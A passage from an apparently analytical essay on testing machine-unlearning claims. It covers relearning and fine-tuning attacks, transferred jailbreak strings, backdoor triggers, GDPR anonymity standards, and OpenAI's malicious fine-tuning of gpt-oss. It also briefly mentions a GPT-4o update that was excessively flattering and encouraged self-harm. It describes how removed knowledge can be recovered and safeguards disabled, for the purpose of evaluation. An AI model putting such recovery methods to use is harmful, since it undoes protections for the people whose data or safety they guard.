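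Some defences seem to help against both relearning and jailbreak prompts. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights where small changes have little effect on what it has forgotten. Shankar and colleagues describe results in which this protects against both attacks. Fan and colleagues saw the same with most methods designed for robustness, although adding adversarial training to RMU brought no consistent gain. These results are a reason to try such methods first, but each new model still needs to be tested against both attacks.

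### When a model changes class

An unlearning claim can also fail, or stop mattering, because people gain new access to a model that hasn't changed.

The largest change comes when the weights become public. A provider might host the circuit-breaking model from the first table and claim, after testing with prompts, that chat users can raise its accuracy to no more than 28%. If the provider then releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy and reach 66%. The claim may still be true of the hosted service, but the service's resistance no longer protects anyone, because a person who wants the knowledge can download the model instead. Any part of the claim that relied on filters or query limits doesn't apply to the copy.

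A theft has the same effect for a smaller group of people, at least until they share the file. It is harder to respond to because the provider may not know about it and so may keep citing its old test.

Released weights also make the hosted model easier to attack. Before the release, chat users could only try strings found on a different model. Afterwards, anyone with the weights can search for strings on the same model that the service runs and post them. For the OrthoGrad model, this could raise the result from 25% to 62%, provided that the service's filters let the string through. Diamant and colleagues' search also uses the original model, so the danger is greatest when the provider unlearned a model that was already public. After a release, the claim about chat users needs a new test, even though their access hasn't changed.

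Opening a fine-tuning service adds a class of attackers who can train the model without having its weights. The earlier result with prompts doesn't show whether the model resists these customers, and the single training step in the Che study suggests that some of them would need very little training to undo the unlearning. The Che result doesn't by itself refute a claim that the service is resistant, because the provider can repeat the unlearning on each customised model before the customer uses it. To support that claim, the provider has to test the model after the unlearning has been repeated.

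Fine-tuning can also affect ordinary chat users. If a company fine-tunes the model as a mathematics tutor, its pupils use a model that the provider's first test didn't cover. Fan and colleagues found that training on mathematics, on judging the tone of sentences and on a reasoning task weakened unlearning, even though the training data contained none of the forgotten material. The pupils might get answers that the original model withheld, without anyone trying to recover them. The provider's claim applies to these pupils only after the provider has tested the tutor.

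An attack can also transfer between models without anyone's access changing. Someone finds a string on an open model, tries it on a hosted one, and publishes it if it works. It is hard to say how often this happens with unlearned models. Che and colleagues tested GCG strings both on the model where they found them and on others, but they generally report the average, so their figures don't show how much less effective a string is on a model other than the one where it was found. The provider can block a known string the same day and truthfully say that the attack no longer works on its service. But its earlier claim that no prompt would recover the knowledge was false before the string appeared, and blocking one string doesn't make it true.

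Providers can also reduce access. The WMDP version of *REBEL* needs the probability of each answer option, so a provider can block that search by no longer returning these probabilities. Prompts already found will keep working until the provider filters them or changes the model.

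## Which attackers must a given claim withstand?

Which attackers a claim must withstand depends on what the developer wanted to remove and who can reach the model. In their July 2026 survey, Shankar and colleagues match five kinds of unwanted content with the access an attacker needs and the depth of forgetting that would stop the attack. The table replaces their box labels with plain descriptions because papers use those labels differently.

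| Unwanted content | What the attacker uses | Depth of forgetting required |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal information | Targeted prompts, tests for training data, relearning | Weakened traces |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anything from jailbreak prompts to full access | Removal |
| Copyrighted text | Prompts that make the model recite it | Suppression |
| Confident falsehoods | Ordinary questions, with no attack | Weakened traces |
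| Backdoors | A secret trigger planted during training | Removal |

The mapping is a useful start, but some of its rows are questionable. Shankar and colleagues treat someone who planted a backdoor as an attacker with inside access, because that person chose the poisoned data and knows the trigger. But if the model is hosted, that person needs only chat access to use the trigger. A claim to have removed a backdoor therefore has to cover chat users who know the trigger, which ordinary test prompts will almost certainly not include.

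Falsehoods don't belong in the scheme. Shankar and colleagues accept that no particular training example causes them, so unlearning has nothing to remove. A user who receives a false answer also isn't trying to recover anything.

Weakening a model's traces of personal information seems too low a standard. Relearning, one of the attacks listed for this kind of information, works by strengthening weak traces. And if the traces narrow a phone number down to ten candidates, a caller can try all ten.

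### Copyrighted text in public weights

Shankar and colleagues consider suppression enough for copyrighted text if the deployment faces only attackers who send prompts to show that the model recites a protected passage. Publishing the weights breaks this condition, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. Hu and colleagues recovered most of a forgotten *Harry Potter* excerpt this way, by training on general facts about the characters.

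Few readers would retrain a model to recover a novel, since buying it is easier. The publisher has a much better reason to try, because it can show the results to a court or a newspaper. It can download the model and train it on summaries of the book. It also has the full text, so it could train the model on half of the chapters and test it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did with facts. Nobody can work out the exact wording of one chapter from another, so if the model reproduced the held-out chapters, that would suggest unlearning had not removed them.

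The developer therefore has to decide what it is claiming. Suppression can support the claim that people who use the released model unaltered won't get the book out of it, but not the claim that the weights no longer hold the book. Relearning experiments don't answer the legal question of whether suppressed text in a model's weights infringes copyright.

### What European law asks about personal data

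*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a request to delete personal data may have nothing to do with suppressing a model's outputs. A patient may want a company to stop holding her medical history even if no user would ever see it.

Data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a company may want to show that its model is anonymous. Under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, information is anonymous if nobody could identify the person it concerns with means "reasonably likely to be used". This test covers identification by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) and by anyone else.

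The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps countries apply the regulation consistently, applied this standard to AI models at the request of the Irish authority. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. These two routes correspond roughly to attacks by weight holders and by chat users.

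The standard protects each person whose data went into the model, so a good average doesn't meet it. If $i$ stands for a person in the training data and $R$ for everyone whose means count, the quantity that has to be insignificant is

$$\max_{i}\;\max_{e\in R}\;\Pr[\,e\text{ obtains personal data about }i\,].$$

Much depends on who belongs in $R$. The most detailed answer so far is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July 2026. The final text may differ, as the draft was open to public consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Under the draft, a company should identify for whom the data is meant to be anonymous, and then consider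 everyone who might get hold of it. Depending on the circumstances, that may include rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Insiders and thieves can therefore matter even when the public can reach a model only through chat.

In the draft, the EDPB also warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and may change. A contractual ban does not count as a legal ban, so a licence that forbids users to extract personal data would not be enough by itself. Companies may generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't.

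A person's means also include help from others. In one of the draft's examples, a business partner can't re-identify the people in a dataset but could easily hire a firm that can, so the technique counts among the partner's means. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuning customer who knows nothing about relearning attacks may be able to pay someone who does.

In another example, a media company shares data with a public authority. The data identifies people only when combined with files on the company's own servers, which the authority cannot lawfully access. The data is therefore anonymous to the authority, but not to criminals who could intercept it and break into the company's poorly protected servers, so the company decides to improve its security. An AI developer that keeps the pre-unlearning checkpoint is in a similar position, since a thief who steals both the original and the unlearned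 model can compare them.

Effective and permanent restrictions on access count in a company's favour, which helps a provider that keeps its weights secure but not one that publishes them. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve and outside information accumulates. The data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough.

#### What a failed test is worth

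The draft guidelines use a comparison much like the one with a reference model. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, explain that an inference relies on a person's data if it works on the trained model but not on a version made without their records. A guess that a patient takes aspirin, based on what most similar patients take, would still work without her records, so it doesn't count against the company.

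But Brännvall and colleagues object that the draft calls for testing without explaining how to design a test or how far to trust its result. They describe a test that tries to recognise training records and wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On a model trained on 1,000 records, it would flag one on average even if nothing leaks. Chance alone would produce three or more flags about 8% of the time. If the model fully exposed two people, the test would typically flag about three records, and the company could easily mistake that for noise. Brännvall and colleagues want developers to first validate such tests on cases with known answers, then report the smallest leak the tests can detect.

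The problem is worse for a single deletion request. A test gets most of its statistical power from combining many records, so it reveals little about one patient. The company also can't repeat the comparison with and without her records once it has deleted the original data.

Under *Opinion 28/2024*, resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) goes further and argues that fine-tuning can't produce a fully anonymous model, because developers have to anonymise while they prepare the underlying model's data and train it. This is too strong as a general rule, since the EDPB wants authorities to judge each case. But the paper is right in practice that a company that removes a patient from its own fine-tuning data hasn't removed her from the model it started with.

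### How OpenAI stood in for a hostile weight holder

Hazardous knowledge comes in degrees, unlike a person's record, which is either recoverable or not, so a developer has to decide how much of it a model can retain. OpenAI had to make that decision in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model web access, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in hacking competitions, where the aim is to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

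The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is a better approximation of an attacker who has the weights than most unlearning papers offer. Few attackers have OpenAI's computing power or experience in training models. Including web access also captures some of the information an unlearned model could look up, which testing the weights alone would miss. But the work covered only biology and cybersecurity, and another team might have found better training data or a better method.

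The test also answers a different question from excess recovery. It measures what an attacked model can do, wherever the ability came from, and compares that with what attackers could already get. If $O$ is the set of open models already available and $S(a,M)$ is now model $M$'s score on dangerous tasks after attack $a$, the added capability is

$$\Delta(M)=\max_{a}S(a,M)-\max_{N\in O}\,\max_{a}S(a,N).$$

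The second term matters because attackers can fine-tune the older models too. A developer who compares a maliciously fine-tuned new model with older models that have not been fine-tuned this way will overestimate what the release adds.

Judging releases by $\Delta$ alone lets small increases add up, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If developers accept anything that adds no more than two points, ten releases could add twenty points without any of them failing the test. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, stays the same from one release to the next. A developer needs both comparisons, since a model that adds nothing new may still be dangerous.

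o3's score needs similar caution because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and close their accounts. A weaker model without any supervision isn't necessarily safer, so o3's score is reassuring mainly because o3 was below the "High" level.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger version of gpt-oss, which nobody can withdraw and which had more than three million downloads a month by March 2026. They also note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. It is therefore realistic to assume that some people who hold the weights of any popular open model will be hostile or careless, and Casper and colleagues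 consider tampering tests necessary for judging the risk.

### Should every method face every attack?

Some researchers want developers to test every unlearning method, whatever its purpose, against a wide range of attacks and measures. Thaker and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" and cite three papers that recommend it, including Lynch and colleagues' work on the *Harry Potter* model and the paper that introduced the MUSE benchmark.

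There is good reason to test claims severely, because developers naturally choose tests that suit their methods, and a model tested for one setting may end up in another. Shankar and colleagues compare current evaluations to a security inspection that checks whether a lock is engaged but never tries to pick it. They want tests against attackers who know which unlearning procedure the developer used and adapt to it. They also argue that evaluations usually assume an attacker who only sends prompts, which understates the threat to most real deployments.

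Thaker and colleagues object that methods built for different threats can't be compared fairly in this way, since protection against stronger attackers may reduce general ability more. Che and colleagues' results with 65 unlearned models show how a combined score can be misleading. Averaging the accuracy after the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack gives 47% for circuit breaking and 32.5% for TAR, so TAR appears much safer. But a chat service faces only prompt attacks, and under those the accuracy was 28% for circuit breaking and 29% for TAR, whose model could barely write a coherent answer.

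Yet Thaker and colleagues also warn that a developer can define a threat model as narrowly as it likes, and that it is harder to determine whether the definition matches reality. A company might choose to assume that nobody will steal its weights because that assumption makes its method look good. The EDPB's list of possible attackers helps check such assumptions, even for knowledge unrelated to personal data, because it starts from who could obtain the material rather than from what the method can withstand.

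Most of the disagreement disappears if testing and judging are separate steps. A developer can run many attacks, publish each result with the access it required, and judge each claim only by the attacks available to the people the claim covers. If a chat provider's claim covers only its chat users, a failure under fine-tuning doesn't make the claim false, but the published result will inform anyone who later wants to release the model's weights. The remaining disagreement is about how much compute the testing takes. Each prompt search in Che and colleagues' study needed thousands of passes through the model, so a small team may have to test only the attacks its own users could attempt.

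Thaker and colleagues also propose reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and calling the blocking of general topics "censorship" or "alignment". This change would stop people from expecting a topic filter to match a retrained model. But it wouldn't make hazardous knowledge in public weights safer, and the developer would still be responsible for what an attacker can recover.

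### One model in three settings

Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer tries limited access before a full open release. The model may then face new attackers at each stage, while its first test result stays the same.

Suppose a company fine-tunes its own unpublished model on the records of 10,000 patients, and 40 of them later ask for deletion. The company uses NPO to unlearn their records. To check the method, it also repeats the fine-tuning once without those records to get a reference model, but it doesn't want to do this for every future request. It plans to offer the unlearned model as a chat service, then add fine-tuning access, and finally publish the weights, and it needs a separate claim for each of these settings.

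| Setting | The claim it needs |
|---|---|
| Chat service | No user, with any prompts that our filters and account limits allow, can learn a deleted patient's details more reliably than if the reference model ran behind the same service. |
| With fine-tuning | No customer who has us train the model on data we accept, and then questions the version we serve after repeating the unlearning, can learn those details more reliably than from the reference model after the same treatment. |
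| Open release | Nobody who downloads this model, and has no earlier version of it, can learn those details through any prompt, training or change to the weights more reliably than from the reference model after the same attack. |

The unlearned model might well satisfy the chat claim, but the company would have to test it with reworded questions, repeated attempts, long conversations and adversarial strings found on other models. If the model refuses to discuss the 40 patients, it may reveal that they asked for deletion, which the claim doesn't cover. Satisfying the claim also wouldn't make the model anonymous under European law, because the weights may still hold the records and an employee or a thief might extract them.

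Whether the claim holds against fine-tuning depends on what the company does after each customer trains the model. A customer might restore a patient's record by training on ordinary medical text about people like her, much as training on general facts restored the *Harry Potter* excerpt. The company therefore has to repeat the unlearning on every customised model and test the model with questions about the 40 patients before the customer can use it. If this is too expensive to do reliably, the company can sell only chat access.

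The company can't repeat anything after an open release. It would do better to publish a model fine-tuned again without the 40 records, since it has already shown that it has the resources to do so once. Such a model satisfies the third claim by construction, provided that the records don't also appear in the original training data.

The words "no earlier version" are fair only if the company has never shared one, and they stop being true once it releases an update. If a forty-first patient asks for deletion next year and the company publishes an updated model, anyone who kept the old file can compare the two. Even if the company stops distributing her data, it can't delete it from other people's computers. It should therefore settle deletion requests before publishing the weights, and consider carefully whether to publish a model trained on patient records at all.

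If the company were removing hazardous knowledge instead of patient records, all three claims would need one more condition. A reference model can learn virology from an attacker's data, or look it up, so matching the reference model doesn't guarantee safety. The company would also have to set a limit on what the attacked model can do, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with its "High" level. The model would have to stay within that limit in each setting, with the tools and documents available there.
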